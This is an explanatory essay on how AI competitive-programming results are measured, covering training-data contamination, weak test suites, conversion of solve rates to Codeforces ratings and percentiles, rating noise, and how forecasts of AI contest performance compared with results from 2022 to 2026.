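Few synthetic problems reach the standard of a top contest. In *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a model modified Codeforces problems and expert contestants graded the results. They judged 61.6% good enough for training a model but only 3.2% good enough for an event like the IOI. The model mostly combined known techniques and rarely produced a problem that needed a new idea. It was also poor at identifying which of its problems were good. Quality ratings from OpenAI's o3 had a correlation of 0.07 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.71 among the experts themselves.

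The checks may also remove the most valuable problems. Wu and colleagues discarded the 37% of problems on which GPT-5 failed every test, assuming they were badly specified. Many probably were, but sound problems that were simply too hard for GPT-5 would also have been discarded. In rStar-Coder, only 7% of the problems based on IOI tasks passed the agreement check, compared with 24% overall. Difficulty can't fully explain the low rate, because it was also 7% for problems based on LeetCode, which are usually easier.

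In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, about 4% of the generated problems were solvable but too hard for the model that wrote them. Developers could use such problems to improve a model beyond its current level if they could reliably find them and check the answers. The positive results so far come mostly from small student models learning from much stronger teacher models. A laboratory that already has the strongest model has no such teacher, and these studies don't show how much another hundred thousand synthetic problems would help it.

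## How leaked problems and weak tests distort the curves

Two kinds of error can inflate the number of contest problems a model is counted as solving. The model's training data may include a problem and its solution, which researchers call contamination, or the tests may accept an incorrect program. These errors tend to raise some models' scores more than others, which can change the slope of a log-linear scaling curve. The slope wouldn't change if every model's score rose by the same number of points.

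### GPT-4 before and after its cut-off

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Horace He, one of the researchers behind APPS, tested it on some of the easiest Codeforces problems. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) followed up with a much larger comparison in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*.

GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021. Researchers collected 6,738 Codeforces problems from before that date and 1,378 from after it, had GPT-4 write one program for each, and recorded the share of tests each program passed. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub projects, as a rough measure of how many copies of a solution the model could have seen. They then estimated how the odds of passing a test changed with this count, allowing for the problem's difficulty, and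 expressed the result as an odds ratio, where 1 means no change.

| Model | Odds ratio before cut-off (95% interval) | Odds ratio after cut-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |

Each odds ratio is for a one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of GitHub mentions. If that is the natural logarithm, a hundredfold increase in mentions multiplies GPT-4's odds of passing by 1.22, which would raise a 50% pass rate to 55%. The link disappeared for problems released after the training cut-off, as expected if copies on GitHub helped only when the model could train on them.

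Five points may understate the total effect of leaks, because solutions to the older problems were also public on Codeforces. GPT-4 may therefore have been trained on problems that nobody had copied to GitHub. But GPT-4 still did better on easy problems than on hard ones after the cut-off, so memorization doesn't explain all of its success.

The mix of problems also changed over time, and the conference version of the study, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (2024), acknowledges that this is hard to separate from contamination. Its evidence from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, is more direct. People normally write a program to solve these puzzles, but the researchers asked GPT-4 for the final answer alone. It got some of the 765 older puzzles right and none of the 72 newer ones. It could hardly have produced the older answers without having memorized them.

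Later models show similar drops. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's pass@1 in Java fell from 52.0% on tasks from before its cut-off to 32.8% on later ones, and in Scala from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are rare in training data, its scores were low throughout and didn't fall. If the newer tasks were harder, those scores should have fallen too, unless they were already too low to show a drop.

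Similar scores on problems from before and after a model's training cut-off are weak evidence that a test is uncontaminated. *Test of Time* found that having a language model rewrite the questions could remove the drop in scores after the cut-off, even on LiveCodeBench, where earlier work had found a clear one.

### Splitting problems by date

Researchers who train their own models can prevent much of this by choosing which problems go into training. Li and colleagues tested how much this choice matters when they built CodeContests for AlphaCode. They ran one solution from each training problem, unchanged, on the validation problems. These programs solved 4.1% of the validation problems when the two sets were split at random, and none when all the training problems were older than the validation problems.

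Before fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model also did better under the random split, solving 0.8% of the validation problems instead of none.

Four points is significant because the best models of 2021 solved less than 10% of competition problems. A system that only looked up old programs would have seemed competitive with them.

Even when training and test problems are split by date, a model can reuse techniques from old problems, as human contestants do. Li and colleagues checked whether AlphaCode also copied long passages from its training data. Its correct programs shared stretches of text with that data about as often as human solutions did, and most of the shared text was routine code for reading input.

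### Larger models gain more from a leak

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measured how contamination changes with scale. The researchers trained models from scratch and deliberately inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training text, some 4 times, some 12 and some as many as 144. They kept another 10,000 questions out. They trained larger models on proportionally more text.

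| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

On unseen questions, accuracy rose about 9 points per tenfold increase in parameters. With four copies of each question in the training data, it rose about 18 points, so a small leak doubled the apparent benefit of size. With 144 copies, even the smallest model had memorised nearly all the questions, and accuracy no longer rose with size.

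Extending these lines to a model with 16 billion parameters gives a forecast of 61% from the clean scores and 85% from the scores with four copies. The higher forecast might be accurate on the leaked questions, so it could pass a backtest and still be useless for predicting results on new ones.

The effect could be sharper on contest problems, where a partly remembered solution scores zero. If a 200-token solution has leaked, a small model that recalls each token with 95% reliability would reproduce the whole program less than once in 20,000 attempts. A larger model with 99% reliability would succeed 13% of the time. Even if neither model could solve the problem unaided, the difference would look on a graph like an ability that appears suddenly with scale.

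More training data has the opposite effect, because models forget leaked questions as training continues. Twelve copies of a question added 18 points to the smallest model's score after training on about 40 tokens per parameter, but had no measurable effect after about 300. A curve of score against training data would be too flat, since the boost from the leak shrinks as real ability grows. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that the effect grew with the number of copies and faded with further training. Questions with 144 copies kept a small advantage to the end, though the researchers suspect those questions were easier.

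Forgetting probably offers less protection against leaks in competitive programming, because developers often train on contest problems near the end of training and sometimes make several passes over them, as Nvidia did with Nemotron-3 Nano. A model would have little time to forget a test problem that leaked into that final stage. However, the controlled tests above all used general benchmark questions, so they don't measure how large the effect is for contest problems.

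### Programs that pass without being right

Weak tests can produce false successes even when every problem is new. Li and colleagues manually examined accepted programs from their 1-billion-parameter model, one for each of 50 problems from each of several datasets.

| Dataset | Average tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | Not applicable |
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
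| CodeContests, before extra tests | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 4% | 46% |

A wrong program doesn't prove that the model failed, since another of its programs for the same problem may have been right. Even so, at the APPS rate, only about 13 of the 32 competition problems that Codex was credited with solving with 1,000 attempts would be genuine solves, though the rate for Codex could well be different.

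To improve CodeContests, Li and colleagues made small random changes to existing test inputs and kept a new test only if 30 correct human solutions all gave the same output. They also dropped validation and test problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer. These changes cut the share of passing programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%. The 4% figure is two programs out of 50, too small a sample to estimate the rate precisely.

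The 46% in the last row includes those two wrong programs, so 42% were correct but too slow. The slow programs passed because Codeforces doesn't fully display tests longer than about 400 characters, which are needed to expose slow programs. For a problem like "Backspace", a method whose steps grow with the square of the length needs only 160,000 steps for 400 letters, but 10 billion for 100,000 letters, far too many for the two-second limit.

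The dataset also rejects some correct programs, because about a quarter of the validation problems have several correct answers and it accepts only one for each.

False positives also distort curves of solve rate against attempts. Say a model can't solve a problem, but one in 10,000 of its wrong programs happens to pass the tests. The problem then counts as solved 0.01% of the time with one attempt, 10% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000. The curve looks as if more attempts help the model find a correct solution. A limit of ten submissions reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

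### Why the hardest problems suffer most

If s is the share of problems a model really solves, and f is the chance that the tests accept a bad program on one of the others, the measured solve rate is

s + (1 − s) × f

If the tests accept 10% of wrong solutions (f = 10%), a model with a true solve rate of 60% on easy problems scores 64%, which is a tolerable error. On hard problems, a model with a true rate of 1% scores 10.9%, and more than nine in ten of its successes are false. A better model with a true rate of 5% on the hard problems scores 14.5%, so the weak tests make a fivefold improvement look like an increase of about a third.

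In practice, f is probably larger for hard problems. Many of them are hard only because of the time limit, and a simple, slow program would solve them without it. This is the most likely reason that AlphaCode's solve rates on the hardest validation problems are implausibly high.

There were only eight of these problems. A plot of them alone would show a gain of almost 10 points between the two largest models, but the real gain may have been zero, as it was on test problems of the same difficulty.

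### Benchmarks with newer problems and better tests

LiveCodeBench, the benchmark reported for most open training recipes, addresses contamination by regularly adding new problems, mainly from LeetCode and the contest site AtCoder. By 2025 the best models solved over 80% of its problems. Zheng and colleagues criticised LiveCodeBench for weak test cases and an unbalanced mix of difficulties. They left LeetCode out of their own benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, because LeetCode's problems are easier and especially likely to have leaked.

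LiveCodeBench Pro had 584 problems by April 2025. The team records each one during the contest, before solutions or discussions appear online, and uses the organisers' official tests. Before each of these contests, at least three experts try to break the tests until no known wrong or slow program passes.

For *AetherCode*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built their own tests for olympiad and university contest problems. They gathered over 30,000 human-written programs, with at least 5 correct and 20 incorrect per problem. Automatically generated tests caught 89.9% of the incorrect programs. The team then recruited 67 experienced contestants to write tests against the rest, until the tests accepted every correct program and rejected every incorrect one. A language model could still make a mistake that no human in the collection had made, but this check is much stricter than counting tests.

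These are first-attempt solve rates on both benchmarks. LiveCodeBench Pro's tiers follow Codeforces difficulty ratings, and its hard problems are rated above 3000. AetherCode's tiers are based on contest results and expert judgement, and its extreme tier contains problems that no contestant solved during the event.

| Model | Pro: easy | Pro: medium | Pro: hard | Aether: easy | Aether: medium | Aether: hard | Aether: extreme |
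|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high effort | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 65.3% | 32.1% | 8.0% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 60.1% | 28.6% | 8.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.9% | 12.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 15.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.9% | 0% | 0% | 23.9% | 5.7% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0% |

With the stricter tests, solve rates fall steadily with difficulty for every model, without the strange rise on the hardest problems in AlphaCode's validation results. This suggests that the stricter tests work.

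The zeros on LiveCodeBench Pro are a floor effect. Its easy and medium scores come in steps of 1.4 points, which implies about 71 problems in each tier. If the hard tier was the same size, a model that could solve 4% of hard problems would score zero about one time in 18. OpenAI's o3 had solved a few Codeforces problems about this hard when it was allowed ten submissions.

AetherCode also shows that weak tests would favour some models over others. Wrong answers made up 70% to 80% of most models' failures, but about half of the failures by Anthropic's Claude models were timeouts, because these models tended to write correct but inefficient programs for difficult problems. A benchmark with only short tests would pass many of those programs and move Claude up the ranking.

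Contamination is harder to rule out. All 18 models that Wang and colleagues list did worse on AetherCode's 56 problems from 2025 than on its 400 from 2024. The score of Alibaba's Qwen3 fell from 11.1% to 2.7% at 8 billion parameters and from 17.7% to 6.7% at 32 billion. The larger model led by 6.6 points on the older problems and 4.0 on the newer ones. A leak would produce this pattern, but so would harder problems in 2025, and the 4-point lead on the newer set amounts to only about two problems.

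*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared models directly with school olympiad contestants. The benchmark has 403 problems from 72 contests held between 2023 and 2025, with an average of 60 official tests per problem. In the version revised in July 2026, which covers 34 models, GPT-5 did best, outperforming about 82% of contestants on average. The best open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, outperformed 60%. The researchers found minimal evidence of contamination when they compared scores across release dates, checked how familiar the models were with the tasks, and measured how closely the models' programs resembled existing code.

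Newer models have overtaken many of these results. The best overall score in the original AetherCode paper was o4-mini's 35.5%. GPT-5 later reached 46%, and ByteDance's contest-trained system reached 61% with far more computation per problem. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) lists scores of 100% on a set of IOI problems for both Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra as of October 2026, so that set no longer distinguishes between the best models. Zheng and colleagues concluded in 2025 that models fell well short of the best humans, but the models they described are now several generations old.

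The perfect IOI scores may reflect leaked problems, because problems and solutions go online after each olympiad and a 2026 model may have trained on any earlier set. But leaks alone can't explain recent progress, since Nvidia's system outscored every human on the IOI 2026 problems before they became public.

### Would live contests solve both problems?

Entering a model in a live contest avoids the main faults. The model can't have trained on unpublished problems, and the official tests are usually much better than those in a research dataset. When Li and colleagues submitted AlphaCode's programs to Codeforces, they saw none of the implausible successes on very hard problems that they had seen in their validation set.

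Live contests are much less useful for drawing a scaling curve because each has so few problems. If a model solves half of all problems at a given level, its score on a 12-problem contest will typically be off by about 14 percentage points through chance, far more than the 1.7 points separating the two largest AlphaCode models. Measuring pass@1000 on 100 problems would take up to 100,000 submissions per model, but Wang and colleagues point out that Codeforces limits how often people can submit and forbids automated access to its judging pages.

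New problems and official tests don't make conditions equal for models and humans either. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with IOI contestants on three tasks and found it ahead on only one. But GPT-5.5 had a single attempt at medium reasoning effort, while the contestants had five hours and up to 50 submissions per task.

A better way to compare model sizes is to collect several hundred problems published after the newest model's training cut-off and run the whole family on them, using official or expert-checked tests. The set is only good for one generation, since the next may train on it. A forecast for a future model therefore has to be tested on problems that don't exist yet, and the test is fair only if those problems are about as hard as the old ones. Codeforces difficulty ratings help match them because they put old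 and new problems on one scale.

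## Turning a solve rate into a rating and a percentile

A rating adjusts a solve rate for the difficulty of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high reasoning setting, solved 75% of the LiveCodeBench Pro problems that use "two pointers", a simple way of scanning a list from two positions. It solved only 37% of those that use a "segment tree", a structure for quickly answering many questions about parts of a list. The segment-tree problems were harder, with an average difficulty of 2629, compared with 1777 for the two-pointer problems. After Zheng and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the model's rating was higher on segment trees (2495) than on two pointers (1923).

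Companies usually announce contest results as a rating or as a percentile, which shows where that rating ranks among other people's. Most scaling curves show a solve rate instead, so comparing them with announced results requires converting the solve rate to a rating and, if the result is a percentile, converting that rating to a percentile.

### One extra problem in six

Take a contest with six problems, at difficulties from 800 to 2800 in steps of 400. The rating formula gives these chances of solving each one:

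| Difficulty | Contestant rated 1200 | Contestant rated 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 1200 | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 1600 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2000 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 2400 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 2800 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Expected total | 1.5 problems (25%) | 2.5 problems (42%) |

One extra solved problem therefore corresponds to about 400 rating points. The solve rate of AlphaCode's largest model rose by 7 percentage points when it went from 1,000 to 10,000 samples per problem. At 16.5 percentage points per 400 rating points, that gain corresponds to about 170 rating points. The last tenfold increase in samples added 3.6 percentage points, which would correspond to about 90 rating points.

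These figures depend on how the difficulties are spread. If the six problems were instead rated from 1000 to 2000 in steps of 200, the 7-point gain would correspond to only about 90 rating points. With the mix of difficulties in AlphaCode's own validation set, it would correspond to about 150. The conversion is also roughly constant only in the middle of the range. Raising the rating from 2800 to 3200 increases the expected solve rate on the original six problems from 90% to 98%, half the usual gain, because the rate is already close to 100%.

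The calculation also assumes that a model's success falls with difficulty in the same way as a person's, which is only roughly true. OpenAI's o3 solved a problem rated 3400 but missed one rated 2000, for which only one of its 1,162 programs was correct.

On a fixed set of problems, the best-fitting rating depends only on how many problems the model solves, not on which ones, because it is the rating at which the formula's expected number of solved problems equals the actual number. Zheng and colleagues recommend such ratings partly because a model gets more credit for solving harder problems, but that happens only when the models being compared faced different problems. If they all faced the same set, the rating is just the solve rate on another scale.

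Applying this rule to o3's solve rates on OpenAI's 102 problems gives the following ratings:

| Programs o3 may submit per problem | Solve rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| One | 45% | about 2110 |
| Ten, chosen at random | 61% | about 2530 |
| Ten, chosen by its scoring function | 72% | about 2830 |

OpenAI's own figure for the last row, based on the places o3 would have taken in the contests, is 2724, so the two methods agree to within about 100 points. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* also reports that ratings based on places were similar to those from a linear prediction using human contestants' average solve rates, which supports treating the conversion as roughly linear. The agreement is a little worse for AlphaCode. Its best validation solve rate, 34.2%, converts to about 1400, while its rating from contest places was 1238. Some of the gap is probably because slow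 programs could pass the validation tests.

### Steady progress looks fast, then slow

Percentiles are far from linear in rating. OpenAI puts a rating of 808 at the 11th percentile and 1258 at the 62nd, so a gain of 450 points raises a model by 51 percentile points. A gain of 510 points, from 2214 to 2724, raises it only from the 98th percentile to the 99.8th. Most contestants have ratings near the middle of the range, so a model passes more people there than at the top for the same gain in rating.

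The next table returns to the six-problem contest. The percentiles are straight-line estimates between the pairs that OpenAI published.

| Expected solve rate | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 11th |
| 25% | 1200 | 55th |
| 42% | 1600 | 84th |
| 58% | 2000 | 95th |
| 75% | 2400 | 99th |
| 90% | 2800 | above 99.8th |

The solve rate rises by 15 to 17 points at every step, while the percentile rises by 44 points, then 29, 11 and 4. Someone who saw only the percentiles might wrongly conclude that a model had improved suddenly and then stalled.

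The share of people with a higher rating fell from 89% to 38% between ratings of 808 and 1258, and from 2% to 0.2% between 2214 and 2724. The later gain was proportionally larger because it cut that share tenfold, while the earlier one cut it by just over half.

### Percentile of whom?

The same rating can correspond to different percentiles, depending on which competitors the researchers count. Li and colleagues compared AlphaCode with everyone who had entered at least one Codeforces contest in the previous six months, and its rating of 1238 was higher than 72% of theirs. A few years later, OpenAI compared its models with the site's leaderboard of active participants, and o1-preview's rating of 1258 was higher than only 62% of theirs.

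Other reports disagree at other levels. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and Zheng and colleagues both give each model a rating and a percentile.

| Source | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 808 | 11th |
| Zheng and colleagues | 804 | 29th |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | 842 | 34th |
| Li and colleagues | 1238 | 72nd |
| OpenAI | 1258 | 62nd |
| OpenAI | 1673 | 89th |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | 1671 | 93rd |
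| OpenAI | 2092 | 96th |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2116 | 98.5th |

The disagreement is widest at low ratings, probably because the definition of an active user matters most there. Counting anyone who has entered a single contest includes many beginners, most of whom are left out if the definition requires several contests. The population of users also changes from year to year. A curve that joins percentiles from different reports can therefore rise or fall even if the models stay the same.

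The percentile also changes when a model is compared with the entrants in particular contests. AlphaCode finished in the top 54.3% on average, so it beat only about 46% of the entrants, even though its rating was higher than those of 72% of recent users. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger contestants compete more often, which would produce this kind of gap. Suppose a site has 100 strong users who enter every contest and 300 weak ones who each enter one in five. A typical contest then has 100 strong entrants and 60 weak ones. A model that beats every weak user and no strong one outperforms 75% of the users but only 37.5% of the entrants.

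### Speed, attempts and hardware

Codeforces ranks contestants by how many problems they solve, how quickly they solve them, and how many wrong submissions they make, so researchers have to decide how quickly a model would have answered.

In Li and colleagues' simulated contests, AlphaCode submitted one program for each problem early on, more around the halfway point and the rest near the end, or sooner if it had already found enough programs that passed the example tests. More chips would have found those programs faster. To show how much speed mattered, the researchers recalculated its place with the smallest and largest possible time penalties:

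| Assumed time penalty | Average place |
|---|---|
| Smallest possible | Top 48.4% |
| From the simulation | Top 54.3% |
| Largest possible | Top 77.2% |

AlphaCode solved the same problems in all three cases, so the 29-point range between the best and worst came entirely from differences in submission time. In one contest it solved a single easy problem after two minutes and finished in the top 46%. If it had submitted the same program at the last moment, it would have finished in the top 96%.

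OpenAI tried to reduce the advantage of speed by giving o3, for each problem it solved, the median score of the human contestants who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. Scoring o3 on its actual thinking time on a very large cluster would have produced a higher rating. Zheng and colleagues estimate that assuming instant answers adds 200 to 300 points to a model's rating. On OpenAI's scale, a gain of 250 points would move a model rated 1258 from the 62nd percentile to about the 78th.

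Removing the limit of ten submissions improved AlphaCode's average place by under three percentage points, from the top 51.4% to the top 48.8%, in the second and third of its three runs. The headline figures show a larger gain, from the top 54.3% to the top 48.8%, because the ten-submission figure also includes the first run. Without the limit, AlphaCode needed an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved, and each wrong one could lower its score. It solved one easy problem only after 359 wrong submissions.

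Allowing ten attempts instead of one makes a much bigger difference. Zheng and colleagues found that it raised o4-mini's rating at medium effort from 1793 to 2334. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini when it could also run code. Zheng and colleagues suspect that running code accounts for most of the remaining gap, but they did not test this directly.

### Rating and model size

To put many models on one scale, *CodeElo* (2025) rated 33 of them under the same rules. The benchmark's software submits each program to Codeforces itself, so the site's own hidden tests decide whether it is correct. A model gets eight attempts at each problem. The researchers work out where it would have placed among the human entrants, then find the rating r that would make this place the expected one:

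m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

Here m is the model's place and rᵢ is the rating of entrant i. Each term in the sum is the probability that entrant i finishes ahead of the model. If a contest had 1,000 entrants, all rated 1400, finishing 91st would give a rating of about 1800 and finishing 10th a rating of about 2200. The final rating is the average over 54 contests.

Within Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder family, the rating rose from 93 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 575 for the one with 32 billion. If the increase was log-linear, that is about 360 rating points per tenfold increase in size. A contestant rated 93 has a 2% chance of solving even the easiest Codeforces problems, and one rated 575 has a 22% chance. On OpenAI's percentile scale, both models would fall below the 11th percentile, so a large rating gain from size would barely change the percentile.

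Extending the line to 320 billion parameters gives a rating of about 940. The next generation of models passed that rating with far fewer parameters. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 1110 without long reasoning and 1785 with it. The version with 4 billion parameters reached 842 without long reasoning and 1671 with it.

Doubling the size of Qwen3 added 268 rating points without long reasoning and 114 with it. The first gain moved the model from the 34th percentile to the 52nd, and the second from the 93rd to the 96th. Size seems to matter less once a model reasons at length, but the percentiles make the difference look much greater than it is. Two sizes are too few to estimate the slope reliably, and Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models partly to imitate larger ones, which may have narrowed the gap between them.

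The programming language also affects the rating. Every model that CodeElo tested in both C++ and Python got a higher rating in C++, which runs faster and so makes it easier to meet the time limits. A switch from Python to C++ could therefore look like a gain from model size or training.

### How uncertain is a rating?

A rating from a single contest is a poor measure of a model's ability. For most models in CodeElo, ratings varied between contests with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, because a weak model solves so few problems that one more makes a large difference. Averaging over 54 contests reduced the uncertainty to about 50 points. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which used a similar method over 51 contests, reports that a 14-billion-parameter model had a rating above 2600 in one contest and below 1000 in another, where it solved no problems.

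In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much a rating can depend on the choices behind it. They gave five models three attempts per problem in eight contests, and ran the whole test three times. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1832 in the first run, 1503 in the second and 1483 in the third, while Kimi K2's stayed between 1919 and 1948.

The order of submissions also affects the rating, since a correct program loses points if wrong ones come before it. In one extreme case, moving the correct program from last to first raised a model's rating by 394 points in a single contest. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average effect was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine.

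The choice of contests had the largest effect. Codeforces runs separate divisions for contestants of different strength, and *When Elo Lies* reports a rating for DeepSeek v3.1 of 2070 in Division 2 but 948 in Division 4, the easiest. In LiveCodeBench Pro, by contrast, most models did better in the easier divisions. The two studies calculated ratings differently, and *When Elo Lies* used only two contests per division, so its figures are noisy. Until researchers can explain the disagreement, it is safest to compare models only on the same contests.

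These uncertainties can be larger than the differences people want to measure. The study cites two published ratings for the same version of DeepSeek-R1, 2029 and 1530, which correspond to about the 95th and 80th percentiles on OpenAI's scale.

A large problem set reduces the effect of chance on a rating, but less than one might expect. If o3's true rating were 2830, chance would typically shift its score on the 102 problems by about 2.5 problems, or 70 rating points. The 95% range would run from roughly 2690 to 2970. Zhou and colleagues estimate such a range without assuming that the formula is exactly right. They draw problems at random from their set of 73, allowing repeats, until they have 73 again, and recalculate the rating. They do this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

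Suppose that a scaling curve predicts the solve rate on the six-problem mix to within 5 percentage points either way. The same error has very different consequences at different levels:

| Predicted solve rate | Rating | Percentile on OpenAI's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 1070 to 1320 | 41st to 66th |
| 53% to 63% | 1880 to 2120 | 94th to 96th |
| 70% to 80% | 2280 to 2530 | 98th to 99th |

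A forecast for a weak model can be reasonably accurate in solve rate but far off in percentile. Correctly forecasting that a strong model will reach the 99th percentile is much easier, so it is weaker evidence that the method works.

Near the top of the scale, large differences in rating become small differences in percentile. Codeforces user dhuamanilu (2026) noted in February that Google had reported a rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think without tools. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) bases its Codeforces result on a single attempt at each of 222 problems with difficulties above 1500. Because o3 was already at the 99.8th percentile, Gemini 3 Deep Think can be at most 0.2 percentile points ahead. Yet by the rating formula, a contestant rated 3455 would finish ahead of one with o3's rating of 2724 about 98.5% of the time.

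## Forecasts and contest results, 2022 to 2026

Few Codeforces users in 2022 expected a machine to reach the top of the site soon. When DeepMind announced AlphaCode that February, a user named Una_Shem asked whether an AI might one day face tourist, one of the most successful contestants, as the chess computer Deep Blue had faced Garry Kasparov. In a popular reply, with 273 net votes, one user doubted that AI would consistently solve problems much harder than AlphaCode's for "~20 years at least". Another ruled out an AI win over tourist "in our century", and a third expected tourist to stay ahead for about ten years.

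A former Go player, who had given up on turning professional after DeepMind's AlphaGo appeared, was more worried. This user remembered that no good player had given AlphaGo a chance against the champion Lee Sedol. The user wrote that AlphaCode could already apply simple algorithms correctly and faced no strong barrier to learning harder ones.

The 20-year forecast proved wrong in under three years, when o3 solved nearly all problems rated up to 2400, well beyond AlphaCode's limit of 1800. Mirzayanov had also been sceptical before he saw AlphaCode's results. DeepMind quotes his reason, that even simple contest problems often require contestants to invent an algorithm as well as program it.

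### Forecasts with probabilities

Casual comments are hard to score because they rarely give a probability. The websites Metaculus and Manifold collect forecasts that do. Metaculus asks users for probabilities or dates and combines the answers. On Manifold, people bet on outcomes, mostly with play money.

Metaculus' *In 2023 will AI win a programming competition?* drew 186 forecasters. A narrower question, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024), drew 489. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) asked for the date when a system would reach a gold-level score on the most recent IOI under the contestants' time and submission limits, with no internet access but no limit on hardware. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* made this a yes-or-no bet with a deadline at the end of 2024, and Manifold later ran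 the same bet for 2025. Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* asked whether any AI would beat the best human rating, then 3985, by the end of 2025.

The last column below is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No). A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Question | Date of forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
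|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins a programming competition in 2023 | 2023 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| AI wins a Codeforces contest in 2024 | 2024 | 0.8% | No | 0.0001 |
| IOI gold before 2025 | 2023, after GPT-4 | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| IOI gold before 2025 | September 2024 | 29% | No | 0.08 |
| IOI gold before 2026 | January 2025 | 84% | Yes | 0.03 |
| Codeforces rating above 3985 before 2026 | January 2025 | 69% | No | 0.48 |
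| Codeforces rating above 3985 before 2026 | July 2025 | 25% | No | 0.06 |
| AI beats the humans at the AtCoder finals of July 2025 | July 2025 | 25% | No | 0.06 |

The "No" for a rating above 3985 is based on published ratings. Gemini 3 Deep Think's rating of 3455, published in February 2026 after the deadline, was still 530 points short.

Most of these scores are good, but several depend heavily on the exact deadline. Metaculus dated the first gold-level IOI result to 3 February 2025, when OpenAI reported o3's score on the 2024 problems, so the bet on gold before 2025 lost by about five weeks. One trader on Manifold had bought Yes in November and early December 2024, when the market was below 10%, counting on someone to test o3 before the year ended. A 10% forecast received a Brier score of 0.01, but would have received 0.81 if the result had come five weeks earlier.

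GPT-4's poor Codeforces rating had also influenced that market, where one trader called it a "definite reason to update towards No". No was the right answer for the 2024 deadline, although OpenAI's later models passed the gold threshold soon afterwards.

Forecasters predicted dates that were too late. The last median on Metaculus was 28 November 2025, almost ten months after the actual date. Half of the forecast probability lay between March 2025 and December 2026, so the result came before that range began.

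After o3, traders made the opposite mistake. In April 2025, traders in Manifold's *Top score on codeforces by an AI model* market put a 72% chance on the best AI rating being 4000 or more at the end of the year, and only about 12% on it being below 3500. OpenAI's best rating had just risen by about a thousand points in three months, and traders seem to have expected similar gains to continue. The market on beating 3985 started at 69% with three traders and was at 25% by July, when it had 25 traders.

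An older Metaculus question, *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021), covers coding problems solved on the first try. The median forecast was 2027 and later May 2027, so years of new results had barely changed it. The question is harder to score because its wording leaves so much open, and the answer depends greatly on which problems are used. In 2025 the best models had already passed 80% on LiveCodeBench but were far below that on AetherCode.

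### All twelve problems at the ICPC

At IOI 2024, OpenAI's entry placed in the 49th percentile. A year later, its system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. This time OpenAI used a group of general-purpose models instead of training one specially for the event.

In September 2025, 139 university teams competed in the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). Teams have five hours for 12 problems, get no partial credit, and are ranked by the number of problems solved, then by total time. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that an advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, eight of them within 45 minutes. That result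 would have placed it second among the teams.

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, which would have won the contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that the system received the problems as the same PDF and had the same five hours as the students. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental reasoning model solved the last and hardest. Willison (2025) adds that the models could run code but had no internet access.

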